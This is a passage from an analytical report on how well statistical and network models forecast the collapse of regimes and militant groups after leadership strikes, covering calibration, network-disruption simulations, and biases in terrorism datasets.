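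Beger and colleagues describe their models as well calibrated. Their list of the 20 countries "most at risk" of irregular leadership change from April to September 2014 allows a rough test. The highest probabilities were 28% for Ukraine, 19% for Bosnia and Herzegovina, 10% for Yemen, 7% for Egypt and 6% for Thailand, and most of the other 15 were 3% or 4%. The 20 probabilities add up to about 1.2, which amounts to a forecast of roughly one irregular change among these countries. One occurred in Thailand in May, when a court removed the prime minister and the army seized power two weeks later.

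The model estimated the chance of collapse at 10% or less for 18 of the 20 governments on the list. It would therefore have been wrong to report the list as 20 governments on the brink, or to fault the model in October because nearly all of them were still in power. One period with one expected event provides little evidence about calibration, but nothing in it suggests that the model overpredicted collapse.

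The next year's forecasts missed in the other direction. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) reviews the forecasts for January to June 2015, which used data up to December 2014. Burkina Faso had the highest probability, at 5.8%, and Yemen ranked below India, which had 3.8%. Houthi rebels had held Yemen's capital since September, and in January they forced President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi to resign. He withdrew his resignation a month later, after escaping to Aden. Someone reading the news in December would probably have ranked Yemen well above India.

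Even so, a forecaster who gives each of more than 100 countries a probability under 4% twice a year should expect a few of them to lose their leaders. The stronger criticism of the Yemen forecast is that the model ranked the country too low when rebels were already in the capital. That ranking did not reflect available information, and it would have been a mistake even if Hadi had stayed in power.

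### What the models do with a leadership strike

Khamenei's death on 28 February 2026 would not have changed any of the four inputs in Goldstone and colleagues' model, such as infant mortality. V-Dem's models use data from the previous year, so an event in February could affect only the following year's forecast, and V-Dem doesn't list leadership strikes among its inputs. A dataset of rulers such as REIGN can record that a new leader has taken office, but the record would look much the same whether the previous ruler was assassinated or retired.

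Beger and colleagues count assassination among the irregular leadership changes they forecast. Their list includes the fall of the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in November 2001, during an American-led war. A model of this kind might have shown a risk that Khamenei would lose power by force, but his death would have counted as the forecast event whether or not the Islamic Republic survived. Like the bets on his departure, such a forecast could be right about the leader but useless for predicting whether the regime would collapse.

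The modellers know about this limit. In January 2017 some readers wondered whether Donald Trump's election had made the United States less stable. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) put the country's risk of a coup attempt that year at 2%, 103rd out of 161, and explained that the models had no variable for Trump. Because they relied on structural features such as wealth and regime type, they couldn't easily account for a break with a country's own traditions. The same limit applies when a foreign air force kills a head of state, which is a sharper break than an election.

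A column for leadership strikes would be easy to add, but it would be almost all zeros, so the model would have to estimate the effect of a strike from a handful of cases.

### The newest systems

Recent systems are designed to react faster. Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, compare the meaning of newspaper headlines from more than 170 countries with examples that describe a coup, a leader evading term limits or an attack on the courts. They use the results to detect such events and to forecast them up to 12 months ahead. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* reports that the detection model was trained on news up to 2014 and tested on news up to October 2025. It also says the forecasts separate higher-risk from lower-risk months relatively well, which is again a claim about ranking.

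News of a strike would reach this system within a month. The system might still not give a sensible probability, because headlines about a dead leader and a burning capital may resemble those before a collapse even when no collapse is coming.

*Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, by political scientist Vilde Djuve and her colleagues, uses more than 230 years of history and over 2,000 regime changes to produce monthly forecasts of breakdown for the next three years. The outcome it predicts is closer to collapse than the Task Force's, and the larger number of cases should help. It also has separate models for coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalisation led by the ruler, but not for removal by a foreign power.

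Some newer models have higher scores than older ones. A preprint, *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning*, reports an AUC of 0.95 for a random forest. Such scores are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the event, the countries and, above all, how the modellers separate training data from test data. If they assign country-years at random, a model can train on Syria in 2012 and 2014 and then predict Syria in 2013, using data from after the year it is predicting.

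In May 2026, RAND's Integrated Strategic Forecasting, an AI system finished that February, gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The Economist, which had requested the forecast, reported it in *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) and thought the figure was higher than many experts would give. The system used no classified intelligence. RAND's staff would have vetted the inputs and output for a government client, but they did not do so for this forecast.

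The figure was close to Polymarket's 17% in mid-May. Over the seven and a half months that remained, it implies a risk of about 3% a month, several times the usual rate for an autocracy. That is defensible for a country under blockade during an uneasy truce. Its Brier score will be 0.04 if the regime is still in place on 31 December.

Users are less enthusiastic about these models than developers are. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, and only where there is already fighting. He considers all the models unreliable for predicting new conflicts, because the data often miss what triggers a crisis.

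### Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024

The recent fall of two governments shows how models can underestimate the risk of collapse. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, two weeks before the last American troops left. In Syria, rebels began an offensive on 27 November 2024 and took Damascus on 8 December, ending more than 50 years of rule by the Assad family.

The Task Force's model, as published in 2010, would have given no probability for Afghanistan in 2021 or Syria in 2024. It forecasts the start of instability, so Goldstone and colleagues left out countries where an episode was already under way, including those where rebels were best placed to overthrow the government. They date Afghanistan's episode from April 1978 and list it as ongoing when their data end in 2003. Under their rules, an episode of civil war ends only after three years with fewer than 100 deaths in each,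 and neither country had come close to that.

Other models can miss collapses for different reasons. Coup forecasts don't cover a rebel army's capture of the capital, so one could have been right about both countries and still given no warning. V-Dem counts only moves down its scale as adverse changes, which excludes the fall of a closed autocracy because it is already at the bottom.

Beger and colleagues' model did cover countries at war. For April to September 2014 it gave Afghanistan a 3% chance of an irregular leadership change. Syria, then in the worst years of its civil war, didn't make the top 20, so its probability was about 2% or less. Bashar al-Assad survived that period and the next ten years. Low probabilities add up, though. A steady 2% every six months from April 2014 to December 2024, about 21 half-years, gives

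1 − 0.98²¹ ≈ 35%

so even a forecaster who was right to expect Assad's survival in any given half-year should have allowed for a substantial chance that he would eventually fall.

Analysts did better on Afghanistan than on Syria. American newspapers reported in June 2021 that US intelligence agencies thought the Afghan government could fall as soon as six months after the withdrawal, and by the second week of August officials were talking of 90 days or less. They were right that the government was at risk but badly overestimated how long it would last. President Biden, by contrast, said on 8 July that a Taliban takeover of the whole country was highly unlikely.

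In the autumn of 2024, few if any prominent analysts predicted that Bashar al-Assad would lose power by Christmas. Syria's front lines had barely moved since 2020, many governments had concluded that he had won, and the Arab League had readmitted Syria in May 2023.

In both cases, foreign protectors had stopped providing the support they gave during the years covered by the data. American air power and money had held up the Afghan army since 2002, and Russia, Iran and Hezbollah had rescued Assad. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. A model trained on the earlier years would have learned that these governments survive rebel attacks, but not that they depended on outside help to do so. This kind of distribution shift makes the forecast probability of collapse too low.

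Neither collapse followed a leadership strike. Presidents Ashraf Ghani and Assad both fled as their armies gave way, so the loss of the leader was a result of the collapse. The two cases can't show how regimes respond to decapitation, but they count against the idea that models err only by predicting too many collapses. Misses like these are also roughly what the error rates imply. With about three collapses a year worldwide, a model that catches 80% of them will miss one every year or two.

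### Militant groups

Forecasting models are much less developed for militant groups than for states. The systems above produce probabilities for states, and the public conflict models that UN agencies use mostly forecast violence. CAST, run by the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará in July 2023, according to The Economist. But predicting attacks accurately is different from predicting whether a group will survive, as the end of the Beltrán Leyva cartel showed.

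Price's hazard model is the nearest equivalent for militant groups, and it does include the loss of a leader. But its hazard ratios don't measure how accurately it forecasts outcomes for groups outside the data used to fit it.

A proper test would hold back whole groups, because otherwise a group that lost several leaders, such as Algeria's GIA, could appear in both the training data and the test data. The test set would also be small. If it held a third of Price's 207 groups, it would include about 44 that lost a leader, and about 13 of those would have ended within two years. If a model identified 70% of those 13, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

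## Do network models exaggerate the effect of removing leaders?

The simplest network models exaggerate the lasting effect of removing leaders, because nobody in them replaces the lost leaders or makes new contacts. Models that allow for recovery usually predict that the damage will fade, though some still predict collapse. The predictions differ mostly because modellers make different assumptions about replacement. Very few researchers have compared either kind of model with the effects of real arrests or killings.

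Network models appeal to people who study militant groups because a modeller can build one from just a map of who is in touch with whom, without a long record of past collapses.

### The basic model

Modellers call the people in a network nodes and the contacts between them links. After deleting some nodes and their links, they usually measure the size of the largest connected part, the biggest group of people who can still reach each other through a chain of contacts.

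*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, the links were random, so most nodes had about the same number. In the second, nodes joined one at a time and tended to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few highly connected hubs and left most nodes with few links.

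In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average number of steps between two nodes unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. When the removal of the most-linked nodes continued, the network broke into small fragments once about 18% of its nodes had gone. The network without hubs lasted until about 28%.

This result doesn't show that an organisation falls apart when it loses its leader. Removing 18% of a 10,000-person network means removing 1,800 people, and a leadership strike rarely kills more than a few dozen. The real networks that Albert and colleagues tested broke up sooner, the internet after losing about 3% and a sample of the web after losing about 7%, but neither is an armed group. *Simultaneous Degradation of Percolation and Cascade Robustness Under Targeted Hub Removal* (2026) extends the method to cascades, in which one failure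 sets off others, but it also removes a large share of the network, the best-connected 10%.

The internet has no central management but still depends on a few hubs. Whether an organisation has a commander is therefore a separate question from whether its contacts run through a few people.

### Ten people and two new links

A made-up example shows how much the estimated effect of removing a leader depends on when the modeller stops measuring. Person 1 is the hub and is linked to each of the other nine people. Those nine form three groups (2–3–4, 5–6–7 and 8–9–10), and the middle person in each group is also linked to its other two members. Person 1 then dies, and the survivors form two new links, first 4–5 and then 7–8.

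| Stage | Largest connected part | Average steps between two of the nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Hub in place | 10 | 1.8 |
| Hub removed | 3 | No route between groups |
| One new link | 6 | No route to the third group |
| Two new links | 9 | 3.3 |

A modeller who stops at the second row will report that the largest connected part shrank by 70%. At the last row the loss is 10%, which is the removed hub itself. The network has still degraded, because a message now takes nearly twice as many steps, but it has not collapsed.

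Even if the survivors formed two new links at random, all nine would be connected again 56% of the time, and six would be connected in nearly all the other cases.

But the survivors need to know whom to contact. Suppose they can form links only with the contacts of their current contacts, a plausible rule for a secret organisation. Person 1 was the only contact the three groups shared, so they never find each other, and the largest connected part stays at three people. Adding recovery to a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the network recovers.

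### A Mafia that never reacts

*Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption* (Ficara, Curreri and colleagues, 2022) applied the basic model to two networks drawn from a 2007 court order against Mafia suspects in Sicily. The first, based on police surveillance of meetings, has 101 people and 256 links. The second, based on phone taps, has 100 people and 124 links, and 47 people appear in both.

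The simulation removed one person at a time and compared several orders of removal, of which random order did the least damage. When it removed the best-connected people first, both networks had broken up by about the 20th removal. That is about a fifth of the members, close to the 18% in the older study.

The simulated Mafia network loses 20 people in a row without adapting. Each run also continued until nobody was left, so every strategy was bound to destroy the network, and the simulation could only compare how quickly they did so. Ficara and colleagues acknowledge that real criminal networks replace missing members and form new ties, and they suggest including this in future simulations.

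The best-connected people were also not necessarily the leaders. The meetings network includes four bosses, but the phone network includes none, perhaps because bosses, according to the paper, keep a low profile and often hide their identities. Deleting hubs from the phone network therefore can't simulate the death of a boss.

According to *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a Brazilian police intelligence network, a network needs time to settle into a new shape after a loss. A model that leaves out recovery is therefore a fair approximation only when further losses come faster than the network can adjust. Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024 came closer to this condition than Iran did in 2026.

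### Networks that reorganise

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), summarised in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), simulated an illegal cannabis-growing network in the Netherlands that could recover after people were removed. They combined Dutch police intelligence from January 2008 to January 2012 with arrest records from the same region and period, and kept only the people involved in growing cannabis. They tested five ways of choosing whom to remove, two based on people's position in the network, two on their skills and one on chance. The survivors made new contacts according to three different rules.

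All five strategies failed to disrupt the network, and in some cases the survivors formed a more efficient one. According to Public Safety Canada, the original network was probably inefficient because nothing had forced it to improve. But the reorganised network also gradually became more visible to the police. A model that measured only connections would miss this and treat the reorganisation as a pure gain for the network.

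Marshak, Rombach and colleagues (2015), in *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network*, point out that nobody new could join this simulated network. That restriction made recovery harder for the criminals, who recovered using only the people they had left.

The most detailed recent model is in *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025). Each simulated person decides whether to commit crimes and whom to deal with. People benefit when their contacts, and their contacts' contacts, fill all the roles a criminal business needs, but they incur a penalty for being visible. The paper adjusts the model until the simulated networks resemble one from Dutch police data, with 295 people, 603 links and 20 roles. In the best fit, the penalty for crime was only about a ninth of the benefit, which presumably helps a network recover.

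Simulated arrests of the most central people reduced crime at first, but the effect didn't last. Some arrests led to more crime with fewer links, making the network harder for the police to see. Crime levels after an intervention differed from earlier levels by up to 50%.

These swings may be less dramatic than they look. In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025, Van Elteren and colleagues scored each intervention by the largest change at any later moment, to capture worst cases, so a brief spike counts as much as a permanent rise. Their standard simulation also has only 30 people in three roles. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes the typical result as smaller, more organised groups instead of collapse. Mexico's cartels have split in a similar way.

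Other simulations agree that recovery matters but disagree about how much. Diviák (2024), in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, started from a real street gang and warns that recovery may leave a network more cohesive than before. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated a darknet drug market with 7,295 users and found that removing important users worked when done on a large scale. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) provides stronger evidence that removals can disrupt a network despite adaptation. It compares simulations with and without adaptation, and removing people who connect separate parts of the network still disrupted it in the fewest steps.

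All these networks consist of criminals who trade with each other, and many have no common boss. These networks are a poor guide to a state or an army, where a successor inherits an office, a budget and people who already take orders from whoever holds the post.

### Leaders and foot soldiers

Gutfraind (2008), in *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model*, leaves out the links and counts people instead. L is the number of leaders, including experts and financiers, and F is the number of foot soldiers. Their numbers change at these rates:

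dL/dt = pF − dL − b

dF/dt = r(mL + F) − dF − k

The group gains leaders by promoting foot soldiers at rate p. It loses a share d of both its leaders and its foot soldiers to desertion, exhaustion and infighting, and the government removes b leaders and k foot soldiers in each period. The group's strength is mL + F, where L is the number of leaders, F is the number of foot soldiers, and m is the number of foot soldiers that one leader is worth. Recruitment is proportional to strength, at rate r, because successful attacks attract recruits.

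The equations produce a threshold, which Gutfraind calls the sink line. A group below it collapses and a group above it grows, even if they start out almost the same size.

Invented numbers show what this means for a leadership strike. Let p = 0.04, d = 0.1, r = 0.2 and m = 10 per year, and let the government remove 9 leaders and 90 foot soldiers a year. Solving the equations shows that the group collapses if

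F + 5L < 450

and grows if the total is above 450. Now take two groups with 50 leaders each, one with 500 foot soldiers and the other with 300. Both are above the line. A single strike then kills all 50 leaders in each group.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| F + 5L before the strike | 750 | 550 |
| F + 5L after the strike | 500 | 300 |
| What follows | 50 leaders again in just under seven years | Collapse in about four years |

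The larger group survives the loss of its entire leadership because it has enough foot soldiers to promote. The smaller group eventually collapses, but it still exists two years after the strike, so a two-year test would record both strikes as failures.

Gutfraind proves that a group is doomed in this model if its strength and its number of foot soldiers are both falling. A group that is losing strength and leaders can often still recover. With the same invented numbers, a group of 70 leaders and 120 foot soldiers would lose strength for about three years and leaders for more than five, then recover because new recruits kept arriving. An observer in the third year could easily mistake the decline for the start of a collapse. Gutfraind thinks al-Qaeda followed a similar path after 2001, when a small, well-trained core suffered heavy losses and a wider network of less skilled recruits took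 its place.

The model makes recovery easier by assuming that potential recruits never run out and that money and weapons never limit growth. But it also assumes that killings never provoke a backlash that brings in new members, which makes recovery harder. Gutfraind didn't fit the equations to data on any real group, because figures on membership over time are scarce.

The equations' biggest simplification for this subject is that they treat all leaders alike. The death of a revered founder reduces L by one, and so does the death of a bomb-maker. If Price is right that some leaders are nearly impossible to replace, the equations understate the effect of killing them.

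### Models in which the top matters most

Marshak and colleagues' model gives much more weight to the person at the top. It starts with a single "kingpin" and adds a fixed number of recruits in each round, mostly under people near the bottom of the hierarchy. Everyone except the kingpin has exactly one superior. The simulated police know only the lowest-ranking criminals at first and must work their way up one person at a time, often reaching dead ends. If they arrest the kingpin, the model counts the whole network as eradicated.

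The model assumes that arresting the kingpin eliminates the whole network. In the paper's illustration, the network has 16 people after three rounds, and five of them report directly to the kingpin. If his arrest removed only him, 15 people would remain in five separate groups, each with its own head. The researchers had in mind the fall of Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel in Colombia, and they note that targeting kingpins has had mixed results in Mexico.

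The model by Marshak and colleagues provides no independent support for the idea that older groups survive the loss of a leader better. In the model, a large, old network collapses just as surely as a small one when the kingpin falls, and age helps only because more layers of subordinates make him harder to reach. Marshak and colleagues conclude that police do best against a network in its early stages. This seems to match both the Dutch cannabis simulation and Price's finding that young groups cope worse with losing a leader, but the reasons are different.

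The results of Gutfraind's equations also depend on how fast a group replaces its leaders. When a group recruits quickly but promotes slowly, losing leaders hurts it more than losing foot soldiers, because it can't easily make new leaders. When promotion is fast, losing foot soldiers hurts it more. The equations can therefore support either side of the argument about leadership strikes, and only data on how fast a particular group replaces its leaders could settle which side applies to it.

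### Hierarchies and cells

Kathleen Carley, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University simulates organisations, built DyNet, a model that compares hierarchies with cellular networks, in which people work in largely separate units. *Understanding the Complexity of Terrorist Networks* (Fellman 2009) reports that DyNet is especially sensitive to differences in how the two types respond to losing a leader. DyNet also distinguishes the immediate response from the eventual one, which the basic model can't do.

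In one of Carley's experiments, ordinary and cellular networks both suffered random but sustained losses, and their members could consult a shared database that was incomplete at first. The database helped ordinary networks most in the long run, after heavy losses. In cellular networks it could make the losses more damaging, because it broke down the divisions between cells that had helped these networks adapt. These results, which Carley called preliminary, suggest that separation between cells can itself make a network more resilient, though losing random members is not the same as losing a leader.

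Fellman concludes more strongly that removing leaders often makes terrorism spread, arguing that the vast majority of the networks concerned are cellular. But the same paper later refers to "the hierarchical nature of terrorist organizations" and uses Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group in South-East Asia, as an example. If one author can describe such groups both ways, a modeller's choice between the two structures may determine the simulation's result in advance.

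Models that leave out recovery still take decentralisation into account. In *Garbage in Garbage out*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) simulated the removal of people from four real networks: a London youth gang, the 'Ndrangheta mafia, a New York cocaine ring and the group behind the Madrid train bombings. The cocaine ring and the Madrid group were more centralised and broke up more easily. On a scale where lower numbers mean a faster break-up, the cocaine ring scored 0.11 and the 'Ndrangheta 0.33. A forecaster who used this model would already expect less damage to a decentralised group, so the model's errors aren't necessarily larger for such groups.

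### Missing people and missing links

Maps of secret organisations are always incomplete, and Yeung and colleagues tested how much this matters. They treated each recorded network as complete and accurate, hid some of its members at random and chose whom to remove using only the visible ones. With 20% of the members hidden, even the best methods for choosing targets lost much of their effect. Wrong links reduced the effect much less than missing people did, unless the errors were widespread.

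A simulation that assumes a complete map of the network therefore overstates what an attacker with an incomplete map could achieve. The evidence is mixed on whether this error is larger for decentralised networks. Leaving people off the map reduced the damage in a similar way in all four networks, but the two decentralised ones were hard to break up even when few people were left off.

Gaps in the map can also distort a forecast directly, in either direction. In the ten-person example, suppose that persons 4 and 5 are old friends and the police don't know it. On the map, the hub's death leaves a largest connected part of three people, but the true figure is six, so the network looks more fragile than it is. If the police have instead never noticed the hub, they see three unconnected groups and can't foresee that one death would separate them.

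Leaders can make these gaps worse on purpose. Yeung and colleagues also simulated leaders who rearranged their contacts to make themselves less conspicuous. This made the centralised networks considerably harder to break up but made little difference to the decentralised ones, whose leaders were already inconspicuous.

### Checking the models against real arrests

The best available check on these models comes from Brazil, where the Federal Police raided a child sexual abuse ring on the dark web between 2014 and 2016. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) compared the arrests with simulated attacks on the same network. Breaking up the network completely would have required removing about 60% of its core users, and the real arrests did about as much damage as removing users at random. Police arrest the people they can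 identify and reach, who may not be those a model would remove first.

That comparison concerns the shape of the network, so it can't show whether the remaining members carried on. Van Elteren and colleagues cite a case that comes closer. In 2020, a joint operation by French, British and Dutch police led to more than 800 arrests, but within months Dutch authorities were making huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon recovered. The trade clearly survived, but it is less clear whether the same networks ran it, since rivals could have taken over their customers. The size of seizures also depends on how hard the police look.

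None of these models gives a probability of collapse by a particular date, so nobody can measure how far they overpredict it. They can be criticised more narrowly, because a measurement taken immediately after a simulated removal is a bad forecast of the organisation's condition a year later. Developers of newer systems accept this. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption*, for example, assumes that the damage from removing central people may be temporary if the network can reconfigure itself.

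*Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (2026) applies a network model to Iran. It predicts that a state's institutions will survive losing individual leaders as long as the robustness of their network stays above a critical value. Iran's survival fits this prediction, but the paper dates from July, four months after Mojtaba Khamenei took over. To use the model on 28 February, a forecaster would have needed a measurement of Iran's robustness from before the strike. If the modeller infers robustness from the regime's survival, the prediction can never fail.

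## How does the historical record skew estimates of fragility?

The historical record makes some estimates of collapse risk too high and others too low, and no one has the data to determine whether the risk is overstated or understated overall. The largest error comes from training a model on data in which collapses are overrepresented, which can make an 8% risk look like 80%. A short formula corrects this. Most of the other errors come from choices about which groups, strikes and endings to count.

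### The 90% claim

In 1992 the political scientist David Rapoport wrote of modern terrorist organisations that "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year", and that nearly half of the rest were gone by their tenth year. He offered no data, and no worldwide data set of terrorist groups existed then. *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips, 2017) found dozens of later works that repeated the figure. Some took it from other people's citations, and one raised it to "well over 90 percent". Rapoport narrowed the claim to left-wing groups in 2004, but most scholars who cite him missed the change.

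Phillips checked the claim against eight worldwide data sets, which the table lists by the researchers who compiled them. Most draw on RAND's records or on the Global Terrorism Database (GTD).

| Data set | Groups | Source | Lasted a year or less | Of the rest, ended before their tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 648 | RAND | 25% | 62% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 586 | RAND | 26% | 35% |
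| Phillips | 633 | RAND and GTD | 28% | 58% |
| Vittori | 100, drawn from 897 | RAND | 59% | – |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 1,414 | ITERATE, a record of cross-border attacks | 67% | – |
| Young and Dugan | 2,223 | GTD | 68% | – |
| Miller | 2,437 | GTD | 71% | – |
| Dugan | About 2,000 | GTD | 74% | 78% |

On average, 52% of groups ended in their first year, so Rapoport's figure greatly overstates how fragile new groups are. His narrower claim about left-wing groups is also wrong, since between 29% and 67% of them ended in their first year in the four data sets that record ideology.

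Longer lists contain more short-lived groups. Jones and Libicki counted 648 groups, while Vittori began with 897 from largely the same records. If Jones and Libicki had included the 249 extra groups and all of them had vanished within a year, the share of groups ending that quickly would have been 46% instead of 25%. Phillips thinks short lists probably miss small groups that died quickly, but long ones may include aliases and cells of larger groups. The GTD also includes drug cartels. Without the three shortest lists, the average across lists rises to 68%, still well below 90%.

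Groups that end in their first year matter little for most leadership strikes, because governments usually target the leaders of groups that are more than a year old. The last column is more relevant. If its figures are spread evenly over nine years, a group past its first year has between a 9% chance (Gaibulloev and Sandler) and a 29% chance (Dugan) of ending in any two-year period. Jordan's two-year figure of 17% falls inside that range. A researcher who compared her figure with the wrong data set could conclude that strikes double the risk of collapse or nearly halve it.

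### Minimum-attack rules

Many researchers include only groups that have carried out a minimum number of attacks. Price required four, at least one of them fatal, because the broader databases include groups that few people would call terrorists. One of these, the Autonomous Decorators, has a single recorded attack, in which members threw bags of paint at Germany's interior ministry. But the rule also excludes violent groups that the police broke up after two or three attacks.

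The average lifespan in Price's data is 16.2 years. To see how much a rule like his can matter, imagine that it removed exactly those groups that ended in their first year, after six months on average. If these made up 52% of all groups, the average lifespan of all groups would be

0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 16.2 ≈ 8 years

or half of Price's figure. If they made up 90%, as Rapoport thought, it would be about two years. *Patterns of Onset and Decline Among Terrorist Organizations* applies a stricter rule, keeping 557 organisations that were active for at least 365 days, so no group in its sample can fail in its first year.

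These rules lower estimates of collapse after a strike. If police arrest the leader of a group that has carried out two attacks and the group is never heard from again, it has collapsed, but Price's data leave it out. Of the 131 groups in his data that lost a leader, 40 (31%) ended within two years. If the rules excluded another 50 groups that lost a leader, and all of them ended that quickly, the true rate would be 90 of 181, or 50%.

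Price's sample is the right one for a group that has already carried out four attacks, one of them fatal, so this error doesn't arise. The exact minimum number of attacks seems to matter little, since Price got consistent results when he required five.

Case studies have a similar bias because, according to Phillips, they tend to focus on groups that lasted for decades. An analyst who reasons from memory will think of FARC, ETA and Hamas, and may underestimate how often lesser-known groups collapse.

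### Which strikes people hear about

Governments have reason to hide failed attempts on enemy leaders, although the intended victims often publicise them. Hidden failures would lead planners to overestimate an operation's chance of success, but they don't change how often collapse follows a leader's death.

In Johnston's data, 46 of 118 attempts (39%) removed the leader. Campaigns ended in about 32% of the years with a removal and 3% of the years with only failed attempts. A new attempt therefore had very roughly a 14% chance of ending the campaign that year. If governments had hidden another 72 failures, as many as Johnston found, the true success rate would be 24% and the chance of ending the campaign would be about 10%. Missing that many failures would make a planner's estimate four percentage points too high.

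A larger error can arise if governments mostly reach the leaders of groups that are already failing. The numbers below are invented for a case in which a strike has no effect.

| | Failing groups | Healthy groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Chance of ending within two years | 40% | 5% | 19% |
| Groups whose leader the government kills | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Expected endings among them | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 of 30 (28%) |
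| Expected endings among the others | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 of 70 (15%) |

Strikes appear to double the risk of collapse even though they have no effect on it. A forecaster who applied the 28% figure to every group would overestimate the risk for a healthy group by 23 percentage points and underestimate it for a failing group by 12.

Johnston's comparison with failed attempts reduces this problem, unless failing groups also guard their leaders less well. Price's check using leaders who died of illness or in accidents is less reassuring, because no group in his data ended in the same year as such a death. His result depends on endings in later years, when many other things could have caused them.

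Other selection effects push estimates down. Governments focus most on the groups that threaten them most, and these are often the strongest. The United States spent nearly ten years after September 11 hunting bin Laden, whose organisation survived him. Officials may also exaggerate the rank of the people they kill, and Rigterink could confirm the target's rank in only 45 of 137 strikes. If collapse followed 20% of true leaders' deaths and 10% of other deaths, a list in which only a third of the dead were true leaders would give a collapse rate of about 13%, seven points too low for true leaders.

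### When does a group count as ended?

Erin Miller's *Patterns of Collective Desistance from Terrorism* identifies two problems in counting endings: deciding what counts as an organisation and what counts as its end.

A group that uses a second name for one attack can look like two groups, one of which ended immediately. If 10 of 100 groups end in their first year, and 20 of the survivors each use an extra name once, a list that counts every name as a group will show 30 endings among 120 groups, a rate of 25% instead of 10%. Real lists may be less vulnerable, because Gaibulloev and Sandler removed repeated names from RAND's records and still found almost the same first-year rate as Jones and Libicki.

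Name changes distort the record more when they follow a strike. Aum Shinrikyo renamed itself Aleph after police arrested its leader, so a researcher who tracked groups by name would record a collapse, even though some members carried on as a much smaller group.

Price's rule for mergers into umbrella organisations added 11 years to the recorded life of the Salvadoran group that joined the FMLN, which lowers estimates of collapse. But Price also counts the FMLN separately, so a single peace agreement in 1991 counts as the end of at least two groups in his data.

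Price treats a group as ended after two years without an attack, but he acknowledges that groups can exist for years without violence while they plan or rebuild. This is a particular problem after a leadership strike, when a group that hides to reorganise may seem to have ended. If five of the 40 groups that Price counts as ending within two years had only paused, the share ending in that time would fall from 31% to 27%.

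Some groups may also appear inactive because their attacks are not attributed to them. According to Price, the GTD attributes 36% of attacks to unknown groups. If each attack has a 36% chance of going unattributed, a group that attacks once a year has a 13% chance (0.36²) of appearing inactive for two years. For a group that attacks twice a year, the chance is under 2%. The error therefore mostly affects weak groups. Rigterink found that groups carried out more unclaimed attacks after losing a leader, so the error may also be larger after a strike.

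A researcher who averages only the lifespans of groups that have ended leaves out those still active when the data stop, including the most durable. Price reports an average of 13.9 years for groups that have ended, against an estimated 16.2 for all groups. If the risk were constant, these averages would imply a 14% and a 12% chance of ending in any two years, so leaving out active groups raises the estimate by about two percentage points. Price's survival model avoids this error by counting groups still active in 2008 as having lasted at least that long.

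His own counts show how easy it is to mix up such figures. He writes that 131 groups had ended and 76 were still active, but his table gives 137 and 70. He may have mistakenly used the numbers of groups that had and had not lost a leader, which are also 131 and 76.

Estimates can also be too low because some groups collapse after the data end. A group that lost its leader in 2007 and fell apart in 2009 counts as a survivor in data that stop in 2008. If ten of the 131 groups lost their leaders less than two years before the data ended and were counted as survivors, the collapse rate among the other 121 would be 33% rather than 31%.

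### Training on too many collapses

Rare events make data collection expensive. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) illustrates this with war data that have 303,814 rows, one for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of the rows (0.34%) are pairs at war. King and Zeng recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, which can save up to 99% of the cost. A researcher studying collapse could do the same and end up with a sample that is half collapses.

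The most common model for such data, logistic regression, calculates a probability from a constant, β₀, and a set of weights on the features of each case. The weights come out right despite the lopsided sample, but the constant is too high because the model has learned that half of all organisations collapse. King and Zeng correct it as follows:

corrected β₀ = estimated β₀ − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

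Here τ is the true share of collapses and ȳ is their share in the sample. If half the sample collapsed and the true rate is 2%, the term in square brackets is 49 × 1, or 49. Subtracting its logarithm from the constant divides the odds of collapse by 49.

Now suppose the uncorrected model gives a country an 80% chance of collapse. That means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 49 gives odds of about 0.082 to 1, and

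0.082 / (1 + 0.082) ≈ 7.5%

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and for a base rate of 20%, roughly the rate for militant groups in the two years after a strike.

| Uncorrected probability | Corrected, if 2% truly collapse | Corrected, if 20% truly collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 28% | 83% |
| 99% | 67% | 96% |

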